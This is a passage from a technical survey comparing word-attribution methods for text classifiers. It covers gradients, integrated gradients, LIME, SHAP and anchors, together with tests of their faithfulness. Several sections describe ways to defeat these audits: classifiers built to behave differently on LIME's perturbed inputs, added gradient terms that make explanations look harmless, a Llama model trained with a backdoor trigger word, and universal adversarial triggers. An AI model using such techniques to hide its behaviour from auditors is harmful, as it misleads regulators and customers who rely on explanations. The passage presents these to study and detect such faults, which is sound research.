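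The choice of baseline seems to matter more than the shape of the path. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bent the path so that it passed near the embeddings of real words. With the padding token as the baseline, their version beat ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and review collection. Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline. The straight path then won in all nine combinations on one test, which measured how far the predicted label's probability fell after removing the top-scoring fifth of the words.

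Enguehard's own method moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and keeps the other words fixed. It beat ordinary integrated gradients on the same test in seven of the nine combinations. However, a property that Enguehard states implies that each word's score, before a rescaling applied to the whole text, equals the output for the full text minus the output with that word masked. This is leave-one-out with masking instead of deletion. It again gives both toy words a score of 0, and n + 1 ordinary calls would produce the same ranking without gradients. Enguehard's calculation with BERT took about five days for 2,000 IMDb reviews.

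Many large language models have no mask token to use as a baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token as the baseline for a model trained with one, and points out that models trained only to predict the next token never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined the path from a zero baseline in one such next-token model, LLaMA-3.2. In their example, the plain gradient attributed the prediction of "liberal" to "Columbia" earlier in the text, while integrated gradients attributed it mostly to the first few tokens. Near the baseline, the gradients were very large and fell mainly on those tokens. Halfway along the path, the highest scores often went to words like "and".

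The design of transformers probably explains part of this. They repeatedly rescale their internal numbers to a standard size, so shrinking an embedding can have little effect until it is almost zero, and much of the change in output then happens close to the baseline. The rescaling also affects gradient times input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proves that the total of this method's scores always changes when they pass through a rescaling step.

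One response is to average the scores over several baselines, such as texts from the training data. *FRInGe* (2026), which reviews such methods, explains that different baselines imply different definitions of a missing word. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one baseline, but the scores then compare the text with a typical text rather than with no text.

Developers can at least test several baselines. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) tried zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average embedding on a transformer that rates how goal-directed a text is. For each baseline, they measured how far the sum of the scores was from the correct total. They left the tokens that mark the start and end of the text unchanged in every baseline so that these tokens received no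 credit. After comparing several gradient-based methods, they chose integrated gradients because it was precise and required a manageable amount of computation.

### Fast answers about tiny changes

The main advantage of gradients is speed. Liu and colleagues timed one example and found that the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027. A plain gradient therefore takes less time than two calls to the model, however long the text is, while leave-one-out needs 301 calls for a 300-word review. Integrated gradients need a forward and a backward pass for every step. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports average times per IMDb review for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model: 0.63 seconds for the plain gradient or gradient times input, 6.45 for integrated gradients, and 17.50 for ReAGent, which repeatedly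 replaces tokens and reruns the model.

The drawback is that a gradient describes only very small changes, and removing or replacing a word is a large one. In the toy review, lowering both a and b from 1 to 0.99 reduces the probability from 0.9 to 0.89993, so the gradient's prediction of no change is almost exactly right. But removing both words reduces the probability to 0.2. Wallace and colleagues have the same problem when they search for a word swap that changes a label, such as "inadequate" for "anyone". They use the gradient to estimate the effect of each swap, then run the classifier on the altered text to check whether the label has changed.

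Despite this, gradients can uncover real faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. Most of the high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for a numeric answer, but the network also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. On hate speech, *DMDIntel* (2026) found that integrated gradients tended to pick out a few openly toxic words and miss others that mattered in context.

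Recent tests on large language models have given conflicting results about which gradient method is best. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model classify IMDb reviews. They measured how much higher the probability of the correct answer was when only the top-ranked tokens remained than when only those tokens were blanked out. A good ranking should produce a large gap. The gap was 11.12 points for integrated gradients, 1.69 for gradient times input and 0.06 for the plain gradient, compared with 1.49 for a random ranking.

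Liu and colleagues instead blanked out top-ranked tokens in passages where a model had to predict the next word, using six models and two datasets. Gradient times input did clearly better than integrated gradients in six of the twelve model and dataset pairs, clearly worse in one, and almost the same in the other five. The first test is closer to text classification, so it is better evidence for a developer with a sentiment classifier, but it covers only one model on one set of reviews.

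Both groups also propose replacements that still need only one forward and one backward pass. Liu and colleagues rank tokens by their effect on the whole set of output probabilities, and this ranking beat the best older method in ten of the twelve combinations. For a classifier with two labels, the ranking is the same as the plain gradient's because a single number determines both probabilities. Jantsch and colleagues replace the gradient with a simplified backward calculation that treats parts of the network as fixed. Their method's gap on the IMDb reviews was 30.17 points, so using a single backward pass does not by itself explain the plain gradient's poor result there.

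## How well do highlighted words match what the classifier used?

Attribution methods can rank the words of the same review very differently, and the rankings alone don't show which is right. Researchers test the methods in two main ways. One is to delete the top-ranked words, or keep only those words, and see whether the prediction changes. The other is to train a classifier to depend on words the researchers chose and check whether a method finds them.

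### Deleting or keeping the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the first idea into two widely used scores. Let r be the highlighted words in a text x, and let f be the probability of the label y that the classifier gives the full text:

comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x without r)

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | r)

High comprehensiveness is good, because deleting the words that the classifier relied on should make it much less sure. Low sufficiency is good, because the highlighted words alone should be enough to keep the probability up. The two-word classifier, applied to "The movie was mediocre, maybe even bad", gives these scores:

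| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "mediocre" and "bad" | 0.7 | 0 |
| "mediocre" | 0 | 0 |
| "maybe" | 0 | 0.7 |
| All seven words | 0.7 | 0 |

"Mediocre" alone gets a perfect sufficiency score even though it is only half of the right answer, so developers need to measure comprehensiveness too. Highlighting the whole review also gets a perfect score, so a fair comparison has to fix the number of highlighted words. DeYoung and colleagues averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Neither score is useful when the label is the classifier's default. For example, every possible highlight of "A warm and funny film" scores 0 on both.

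ERASER contains seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six of them. On SNLI sentence pairs, deleting LIME's top-ranked words lowered the predicted label's probability by 0.437 on average, compared with 0.180 for a simple gradient and 0.081 for a random ranking.

On film reviews, attention weights, which control how the network mixes information from different tokens, ranked words in closest agreement with the human markings, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. But deleting the top words by attention lowered the probability by only 0.129, against 0.187 for LIME, so the attention ranking was less faithful to what the classifier used.

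Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, reached a different conclusion about LIME. They compared methods on three datasets and three kinds of network, masking the top-ranked tokens in steps of 10%, up to 100%, and measuring how much the classifier's performance fell. Gradient methods did best on this test. They also ranked first or second in all nine combinations of dataset and network when scores were averaged over five properties, including agreement with human markings, while LIME ranked first in two.

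That average is a poor guide to faithfulness. For BERT on film reviews, random scores got 0.517 and masking one token at a time got 0.323. The result can also depend on how a token's gradient is reduced to one number. For BERT on tweets, gradient times input scored 0.754 when Atanasova and colleagues took the length of the resulting vector and 0.307 when they took the average of its entries. Two studies of "the gradient method" may therefore have tested quite different calculations, which could explain part of the conflict with ERASER.

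### Planting a shortcut

In the second kind of test, the experimenter knows the right answer in advance. Bastings and colleagues started with three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full IMDb reviews, and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of existing texts, inserted special tokens into the copies, and set the labels according to those tokens alone. They used three rules:

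- one token decides the label;
- one token decides the label, but only if a second special token is also present;
- the order of two tokens decides the label.

For the two-token rules, some ordinary texts also had a single special token added but kept their labels, so the classifier had to learn the combination.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, accuracy was at least 99.7%. Classifiers trained on the original data got 50% on the same texts, so the other words didn't help and the planted tokens had to be the most important ones. Each method's precision is the share of its top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting only the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others. The table shows the lowest and highest precision over the nine combinations of dataset and rule. An LSTM is an older kind of network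 that processes a text one token at a time.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| LIME with 3,000 samples | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Average of the gradient | 0.38–0.45 | 0.20–0.60 |

For BERT, the length of the gradient identified the planted tokens almost perfectly, while the average of the gradient's components found fewer than half of them. For the LSTM, the gradient's length usually found only one of the two tokens in a two-token shortcut. LIME was never clearly the best method for BERT, but it performed fairly well on both networks.

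With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine BERT tests, probably because of the rescaling inside transformers.

A method that found an easy shortcut could still miss a harder one. Gradient times input always found the token in the LSTM when the shortcut was a single token, but its precision fell to 0.35 on IMDb reviews when a second token also had to be present.

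These tests don't cover cases where either of two words is enough on its own, because under all three rules, removing any planted token destroys the signal. The toy review is such a case, and both leave-one-out and the plain gradient give its two important words a score of 0. The special tokens were also new to the classifier's vocabulary, and may be easier to find than ordinary words.

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, looked for a naturally occurring shortcut. At least 12% of IMDb reviews contain a rating such as "3 out of 10", which reveals the label. The researchers took 2,500 reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled negative, kept the five tokens with the longest gradients in each, and sorted the reviews into five groups by those tokens. In one group, 98% of the reviews contained a rating.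 But that group held only half of the 245 reviews with ratings, because most of the others had at most one digit among their top five tokens. Integrated gradients did poorly at this task. So gradient length can reveal a real shortcut in BERT, although a developer would need to look at many reviews together to see it.

### Texts unlike anything in the training data

Deletion tests and many attribution methods depend on the classifier's output for texts with words missing. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that relying on these outputs undermines both the explanations and the tests.

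Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. The altered input is always a lone mask token, which never appeared in this training. The classifier's output for it will depend largely on its random starting weights and other training choices, and every importance score depends on that output. Yet people expect these scores to reflect what the classifier learned from its data.

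Hase and colleagues argue that when a trained classifier's confidence drops after words are removed, removing the words is the obvious cause. They therefore reject this version of earlier critics' complaint, that nobody can tell whether the drop comes from missing information or from the strangeness of the text.

The drop in accuracy depends heavily on how the words are removed. For BERT on film-review sentences, replacing words with all-zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than replacing the same words with mask tokens.

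Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on both each text and a copy of it that keeps at most half of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

The extra training also changed the faithfulness scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the best of many random highlights for each text averaged 56 points for comprehensiveness with ordinary classifiers and 32 with the retrained ones. Much of the higher figure may have come from odd behaviour on odd texts. The order of the main methods was more stable. LIME beat integrated gradients on both measures, with and without the extra training, on all five datasets in the main comparison.

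The same experiments show a weakness in using these scores to choose the best method. The random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, and a better search that Hase and colleagues designed and recommend did best of all. But a search that looks for the highest score will tend to find high scores, so showing that its highlights are more faithful requires a separate kind of test.

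In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extended retraining by masking anywhere from none to all of the tokens in half of each training batch. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, lost no accuracy on unmasked texts across 16 datasets, and in nearly all cases a statistical test no longer flagged masked texts as unusual. The researchers then masked the top-ranked tokens in steps, recomputed the ranking after each step, and measured how much faster performance fell than under random masking.

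On film-review sentences, masking one token at a time scored 51.6, integrated gradients 31.8 and the length of the gradient 12.2. Much of this gap arises because the first two methods give signed scores, which show whether a word supports the label or counts against it, while a length has no sign. The sign matters because performance suffers only when the words removed are ones that support the label. When Madsen and colleagues dropped the signs, the first two methods fell to 16.6 and 13.7.

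Retraining is a good option for developers who can choose how to train their classifier. It doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision a classifier has already made, because retraining produces a different classifier.

Another response, used in *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), is to remove words as LIME does and then have a large language model fill the gaps with sensible ones. Half of the 20 samples for each text are meant to keep the original label and half to change it. LIME-LLM leaves the remaining words unchanged, whereas free paraphrasing changes many things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the prediction.

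Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on 150 texts with BERT classifiers. Their score amounts to the chance that LIME-LLM ranks a word marked by people above an unmarked one, so a random ranking would get 0.5.

| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |

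This test measures plausibility, and the attention results from ERASER show that plausibility and faithfulness can diverge, so that one is high when the other is low. The test may also favour LIME-LLM, which deliberately removes words that look important, such as strong sentiment words, because people tend to mark those same words. The sentiment score also depends on the language model, falling from 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.578 with GPT-4.1. Fluent rewrites are a reasonable way to avoid unnatural texts, but these results don't show that they make explanations more faithful.

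### Why methods disagree

Attribution methods tend to contradict one another, which Krishna and colleagues called the "disagreement problem". *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* suggests that this doesn't have to mean most of the methods are wrong, because each fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour in some neighbourhood of the text, and different methods use different neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood might be tiny shifts in the embeddings or every possible deletion, so "mediocre" in the toy review can correctly score 0 under one method and 0.35 under another.

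If this is right, agreement between methods is a bad test of faithfulness. Madsen and colleagues similarly criticize early studies that compared attention with gradients and leave-one-out, because such a comparison assumes that the methods were already faithful.

Some disagreements are errors, though. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small networks by hand so that they knew the right scores. One network computes whether at least one of its inputs is true, the same logic as the toy classifier's "mediocre or bad". Two methods for estimating Shapley values should agree closely on this network, but direct sampling had an error of 0.010 and KernelSHAP an error of 0.352.

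In another test, DeepLIFT, a method that compares each input with a baseline, gave large scores to inputs that could not affect the output because of a bug in Captum, a popular attribution library. Fixing the bug reduced the error from 62.9 to 0. A developer who gets conflicting highlights should first check whether the methods use the same neighbourhood. If they do, the cause may be the software or the number of samples.

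### Explanations designed to look harmless

A dishonest developer can also exploit the unnatural texts. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how to build a classifier that behaves one way on real inputs and another way on the altered inputs that these methods create. A version of the toy classifier would apply the usual rule about "mediocre" and "bad" to complete, ordinary sentences, but look only for "maybe" if words were missing. Nearly all of LIME's samples have missing words, so LIME would highlight "maybe", although that word has no effect on its predictions for real reviews.

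Also in 2020, Wang and colleagues showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that gradients are open to a different trick: someone can merge a text classifier with a second network that has large gradients on harmless words but hardly affects the predictions. The toy formula shows how. Let c mark the presence of "maybe", and add the term 0.001 · sin(1000(c − 1)) to the probability. The term never changes the probability by more than 0.001, but its gradient at c = 1 is 1. The gradients for "mediocre" and "bad" are both 0 in this review, so the plain gradient highlights only "maybe". Integrated gradients would resist this particular trick, giving "maybe" just 0.0008, because their scores have to add up to the change in output.

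Both attacks require someone who controls the model and wants to mislead. They matter little to developers who examine their own classifiers, but a lot to a regulator or customer who has to rely on explanations from the company that built the system. Fluent rewrites should make the first attack harder, since the classifier could no longer recognise a test by its missing words.

A truthful explanation can also be uninformative. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might label a random sample of other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They proved for tabular data that a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP scores are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. This is because a flexible enough model can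 match the explanation at one point and do almost anything elsewhere.

The same explanations are informative when the recipient knows that the model is simple, for instance that the tree is shallow or that gradients and curvature are small. Günther and colleagues think their negative result matters less for debugging than for legal or safety-critical uses. The result gives regulators a good reason to ask for evidence of a model's stability along with its explanations.

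### Which methods the evidence now supports

The most direct recent test also comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to give one fixed response whenever a certain trigger word appeared in the prompt. They then measured what share of each method's total score went to that word.

| Method | Share of the score on the trigger word |
|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 1.000 |
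| Shapley values by sampling | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.040 |

This model generates text, so the result may not fully apply to classifiers. The test also favored the best-performing method, because a single word caused the response. In a second version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, no method assigned more than 0.078 of its score to that word.

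Overall, methods that remove or mask whole words have the best support. LIME did better than gradients in ERASER and better than integrated gradients in the experiments of Hase and colleagues, and masking one word at a time did well after suitable retraining. Removing one word at a time is a sensible first step because it takes few model calls, but it misses words that can stand in for each other. If a developer suspects a text contains such words, it makes sense to also use LIME or sampled Shapley values.

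The length of the gradient is a good, fast choice for BERT, where it found planted shortcuts more reliably than any other method. There is little reason to extend that advice to newer models, since the plain gradient did worse than a random ranking when Jantsch and colleagues tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Integrated gradients are harder to judge because their results varied so much. They were clearly better than chance in that test, but nearly useless for finding the trigger word in the smaller Llama model. In Lee and colleagues' hand-built "at least one" network, they had no error, while gradient times input had an error of 3.287. The choice of baseline probably explains some of this variation, so I would not rely on integrated gradients for a new classifier without first testing them on it.

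The sign of a score may also be less reliable than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP and integrated gradients to a language model's internal features rather than to words. The scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect of altering each feature, but no reliable correlation with the direction of that effect.

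There is still little evidence about large language models as classifiers, partly because of the computation involved. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) describes SHAP as underexplored for this use because it needs so many runs of the model. Developers who can train their own classifier can compare the methods themselves by training a second copy with a planted shortcut of the kind they are worried about and checking which method reveals it.

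## Which words in a text are enough to hold the prediction in place?

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, show how a word's score in one text can mislead a reader about other texts. Their sentiment classifier labels "This movie is not bad" positive, and LIME gives "not" a positive score in that sentence. A reader who expected "not" to have the same effect in "not good" would be wrong.

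An anchor avoids this problem because it lists words that together are enough to keep the label unchanged, here "not" and "bad". If either word is missing, the rule doesn't apply, so a developer shouldn't conclude anything from it.

A short anchor can expose a fault quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues used anchors to explain a network's answers to questions about a photograph of a dog. For the question "What animal is featured in this picture?", the anchor was the single word "What", and the network also answered "dog" when asked about the floor. An earlier version of the method, outlined in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), showed that a similar network answered "2" to almost any question containing "many".

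### Precision and coverage

Let x be the text, f(x) its label and A a set of words from x. The method also needs some way of producing random variations z of the text. It then measures two things:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z contains A )

coverage(A) = P( z contains A )

Precision is the share of variations that keep the label when the anchor words stay in place. A variation that lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.51 still counts as a success, because the label doesn't change. Coverage is the share of all variations that the rule applies to.

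The aim is to find the anchor with the widest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. A program can only estimate precision from samples, so Ribeiro and colleagues require the anchor to reach 0.95 with high probability. The whole text is always a valid anchor, with a precision of 1, but it is useless as an explanation because it applies to almost no other text.

Both quantities depend on how the program varies the text. Ribeiro and colleagues describe replacing words outside the anchor with random words of the same part of speech, choosing words with similar embeddings more often. By default, however, their published code effectively gives each word outside the anchor a 50% chance of being replaced with a placeholder, according to *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023).

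Each variation keeps or drops each word by a coin flip, so it keeps k particular words with probability 1/2ᵏ. Coverage is therefore 0.5 for any one-word anchor and 0.25 for any two-word anchor, and shorter anchors always have wider coverage. For this reason, the default implementation looks for the shortest anchor that is precise enough. Lopardo and colleagues also justify this choice on practical grounds, since measuring coverage on real documents is slow and often no collection of documents is available.

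Coverage computed from coin flips doesn't reflect how often a word appears in real reviews. Far more reviews contain "bad" than "mediocre", so a rule about "bad" would be useful more often, but both words get a coverage of 0.5.

### How the search works

A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible anchors, too many to test one by one. The search builds them up from nothing:

1. Start with the empty anchor, which fixes no words.
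2. Make new candidates by adding one more word from the text to each anchor kept so far.
3. Sample variations for each candidate and estimate its precision.
4. Keep the ten candidates with the highest estimates.
5. If any of these reliably reaches 0.95, record the one with the widest coverage.
6. Repeat from step 2, and stop when no new candidate has wider coverage than the recorded anchor.

Most of the model calls happen in step 3, and confidence bounds limit how many are needed. Suppose the label stays the same in all ten variations that keep the word "bad". The word's true precision could still be 0.8, because a word with that precision would produce this result about 11% of the time. After 59 out of 59, a precision below 0.95 is implausible, because it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

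The KL-LUCB algorithm uses bounds of this kind to decide which candidates to sample next. It compares the weakest candidate it would keep with the strongest one it would drop, and samples more variations of both until it can tell them apart to within a tolerance of 0.1. It therefore makes few calls to the classifier for clearly bad candidates.

Keeping ten candidates instead of one is called beam search. It matters for phrases such as "never fails to impress", where "never" and "fails" hold the prediction in place only together. A search that kept only the best single word could start with a different word and could not drop it later. The stopping rule in step 6 is safe because adding a word to an anchor never increases its coverage.

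### Two right answers for one review

The two-word classifier labels "The movie was mediocre, maybe even bad" negative because the review contains "mediocre" or "bad". With coin-flip masking, both words disappear together a quarter of the time, and the label then changes to positive. The empty anchor therefore has a precision of 0.75.

| Anchor | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No words | 0.75 | 1 |
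| "maybe" | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "bad" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "mediocre" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "mediocre" and "bad" | 1 | 0.25 |

"Bad" and "mediocre" are equally good answers, but the method returns only one of them. The definition doesn't determine which, so the choice depends on chance or on the order in which the program lists the words. A developer who sees only "bad" could easily conclude that the classifier ignores "mediocre".

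The same thing happens with trained classifiers. A tutorial for Alibi, an explanation library from the company Seldon, explains why a logistic regression model labels a sentence negative when it calls a film a "visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style". An older version of the tutorial, Alibi's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment*, reports the anchor "exercise", while the newer version, Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment*, reports "flashy", each with a precision of 0.99. Both versions used masking, and their classifiers had the same test accuracy to three decimal places.

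The anchor "bad" means that this word is enough for the prediction here, not that the prediction needs it, so the anchor doesn't conflict with the word's scores of 0 from leave-one-out and 0.35 from Shapley values. The scores have the advantage of treating the two words alike, whereas the anchor includes one and omits the other. But only the anchor shows that one of the words would have been enough.

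Anchors also work well when a prediction needs no particular word. For "A warm and funny film", which the toy classifier labels positive by default, the empty anchor has a precision of 1. Seldon's *Anchors*, the guide to its version of the method, explains that an empty anchor means no subset of the features is needed to hold the prediction in place, which can be typical when one label is much more common than the others.

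The opposite case is a prediction close to the boundary between two labels, where almost any change to the input would flip it. Ribeiro and colleagues show an income classifier that was only 57% sure of its answer about one person, and the anchor had to fix nine of the twelve facts in that person's record. Such a rule shows little except that the case is close, and the researchers suggest that LIME may be more useful there.

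### What the method selects from simple classifiers

Lopardo and colleagues worked out which anchors the method should return for classifiers simple enough to analyse. Their proofs assume a search over all possible anchors, coin-flip masking, and a classifier that uses only how often each word occurs, adjusted for the word's general rarity. The default search returns similar but not identical anchors. For a logistic regression model, the anchors from the two searches had an average overlap of 0.90 on short restaurant reviews and 0.71 on longer Yelp reviews, where overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two anchors combined.

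Under these assumptions, a word that the classifier ignores never appears in the anchor, but the default search sometimes includes one. Lopardo and colleagues ran it 100 times on a text containing "indie", a word the classifier gave zero weight, and "indie" appeared in four different anchors.

For a linear classifier and a long text, the method approximately ranks the words by weight times rarity and adds them from the top until the precision reaches 0.95. It never adds words that count against the label. This is reassuring because a person reading the weights would pick the same words.

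Experiments supported the ranking mainly for uncertain predictions. The overlap between the anchors and the top-ranked words was 0.69 on restaurant reviews, 0.35 on Yelp and 0.32 on IMDb. It rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 when the classifier's probability was below 0.75. When the classifier is confident, its label stays the same even after many words are removed from the text, so many different anchors pass the 0.95 threshold and the default search picks among them more or less at random. A one-word anchor for a very confident prediction therefore deserves little weight. Running the search several times would show whether it keeps returning the same word.

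Small neural networks behaved much like linear classifiers, with the gradient in place of the weight. The overlap with words ranked by gradient times rarity was between 0.45 and 0.76 on all texts and between 0.68 and 0.83 on the least certain ones. These networks worked from word counts, so the result may not hold for transformers, which also use word order.

Repeating a word can remove it from the anchor even though the classifier still needs it. For example, a classifier might label a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!" the anchor is correctly both words. If "very" occurs m times, the anchor "good" fails only when the coin flips mask every "very", so its precision is 1 − 1/2ᵐ. That is 0.94 for four occurrences and 0.97 for five, so at the fifth "very", "good" alone passes the threshold and "very" disappears from the explanation. Lopardo and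 colleagues confirmed this with the default implementation.

### Anchors and LIME on the same classifiers

LIME doesn't have this problem because it deletes every occurrence of a word at once. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) ran both methods 100 times on simple classifiers and found larger differences than this one.

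One of their classifiers labels a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives "good" the highest score and gives "not" and "bad" equal, smaller scores. The anchor is "good" alone, because it is shorter than the pair "not" and "bad". "Good" is also the anchor for a classifier that checks only for that word, so a developer couldn't distinguish the two classifiers by their anchors.

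In another test, a linear classifier gave "good" a weight of +5 and "love" a weight of −1. LIME's scores showed the effect of both words. The anchor was again "good" alone, so it left out the negative weight on "love", a fault that most developers would want to know about.

Lopardo and Garreau then compared each explanation with the words that contributed most to a logistic regression model's predictions. The anchors' average overlap with these words was 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on IMDb. LIME did better and took less time. Finding an anchor took an average of 0.19 seconds for a restaurant review but almost 34 seconds for an IMDb review.

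The comparison favours LIME, though, because it measures how well a method finds the most important words. An anchor only has to be sufficient, and Lopardo and Garreau acknowledge that a sufficient set need not contain the words with the largest contributions. Their results are a good reason not to read an anchor as a list of everything that mattered, but they don't show that the rules are wrong.

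### Why 0.95 is no guarantee for real texts

An anchor's precision describes artificial variations of one text. Masking only removes words, while other reviews contain words the original lacks. Suppose a classifier follows the toy rule, except that it labels any text containing "masterpiece" positive. The anchor "bad" still has a precision of 1 for the toy review, because no masked version of it contains "masterpiece". But the classifier would label "There isn't a bad scene in this masterpiece" positive.

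Alibi's tutorials show how much the method of variation matters. They explain the same sentence about the "visually flashy" film in up to five ways, with the reported precision in brackets:

| How the other words vary | Anchor in the older version | Anchor in the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | "exercise" (0.99) | "flashy" (0.99) |
| Replaced with similar words | "flashy", "emotionally" (0.96) | "exercise", "vapid" (0.99) |
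| Replaced with only the most similar words | "flashy" (0.99) | "exercise", "flashy" (1.00) |
| Filled in by a language model, all at once | not tried | "exercise", "flashy", "opaque" (0.95) |
| Filled in by a language model, one by one | not tried | "flashy", "exercise", "vapid" (0.96) |

In the newer version, the anchor grows from one word to three as the variations become more like real sentences. The one-word rule about "flashy" held mainly because the masked texts contained little that could contradict it, whereas a language model can add praise. One of its versions, which described a "deeply enjoyable exercise in imagination", got a positive label despite containing all three anchor words. Lopardo and colleagues also found that anchors became longer when the gaps were filled by BERT rather than with a placeholder, and that the search took ten times as long.

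Exceptions can also be concentrated in the cases that matter most. In the example with five occurrences of "very", the anchor "good" has a precision of 0.97. But the classifier requires "very", so it labels every review with "good" but not "very" as negative. Such reviews are common in real data, so the rule "if the review contains 'good', the label is positive" would be wrong there far more than 3% of the time.

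Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on unseen data for three tables of personal and financial records. Average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, close to or above the target. But for these tables, the program filled in the facts outside the anchor from real records, so its variations resembled the test data. These results are therefore not a reason to expect the same precision with masked sentences.

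Two anchors can also contradict each other when a new text contains one anchor for "positive" and another for "negative". Ribeiro and colleagues think this is unlikely and suggest raising the precision threshold if it happens. A higher threshold helps only if the variations include the kind of text that caused the conflict. Günther and colleagues also prove that an anchor with a precision below 1 is uninformative when the model could be any decision tree.

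A developer with a collection of real reviews can check an anchor more simply by finding the reviews that contain it and counting how many get the predicted label. This works well for one-word anchors, but few reviews will contain all the words of a long anchor.

### Faster searches and rules from training texts

Long anchors seem common with large language models. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) used the method to explain an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. The average anchor had 4.34 words and took 513 seconds to find.

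Yu and colleagues reduce the time to 59 seconds by reusing earlier work. For each text it explains, their method stores an unfinished rule with a precision of about 0.8. When a similar text arrives, the method replaces the words in the stored rule with the closest words in the new text, for instance "best" with "nice", and continues the search from there. The anchors become slightly longer, at 5.39 words on average, but must still reach a precision of 0.95. The speedup is useful because slowness is a real obstacle to using anchors with models of this size, but it doesn't change what the precision measures.

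*DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) addresses the narrowness of anchors more directly by starting from the training data instead of a single text. The method finds word sequences that occur often in the training texts and strongly coincide with one of the classifier's predictions, then places each sequence in contexts taken from other texts. If the prediction stays the same, the sequence becomes a rule. One rule was that "because he's" leads to a negative label, which is plainly an artifact. When Zhang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data for a question-answering dataset, the method found all of them.

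These rules are more likely than an anchor to hold across texts, because the surrounding words come from many texts. But DISCO uses only neutral contexts, where the classifier gives each label a probability close to 0.5. Weak evidence is enough to decide the label there, so a rule that passes the test may still fail in a review with strong words for the other label.

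## Which words push almost any text towards one label?

When added to texts that the classifier already labels correctly, a universal trigger must switch most of them to one chosen label, which is a harder test than DISCO's neutral contexts. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, devised a search for such words. They were partly concerned with security, since a spammer could reuse a trigger on every message. A word that works on thousands of unrelated texts is also evidence of a rule that the classifier applies nearly everywhere. An anchor for a single text can't provide that evidence.

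The two-word toy classifier has two universal triggers towards "negative". Adding "bad" or "mediocre" to a review that contains neither raises the probability of "negative" from 0.2 to 0.9, whatever the review's other words are. The classifier has no trigger towards "positive", because adding words can't remove "bad" from a review.

### How the search works

The aim is to find the trigger t with the lowest average loss for the target label y over a set of N texts:

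t* = argminₜ (1/N) · Σₓ −ln f(y | t + x)

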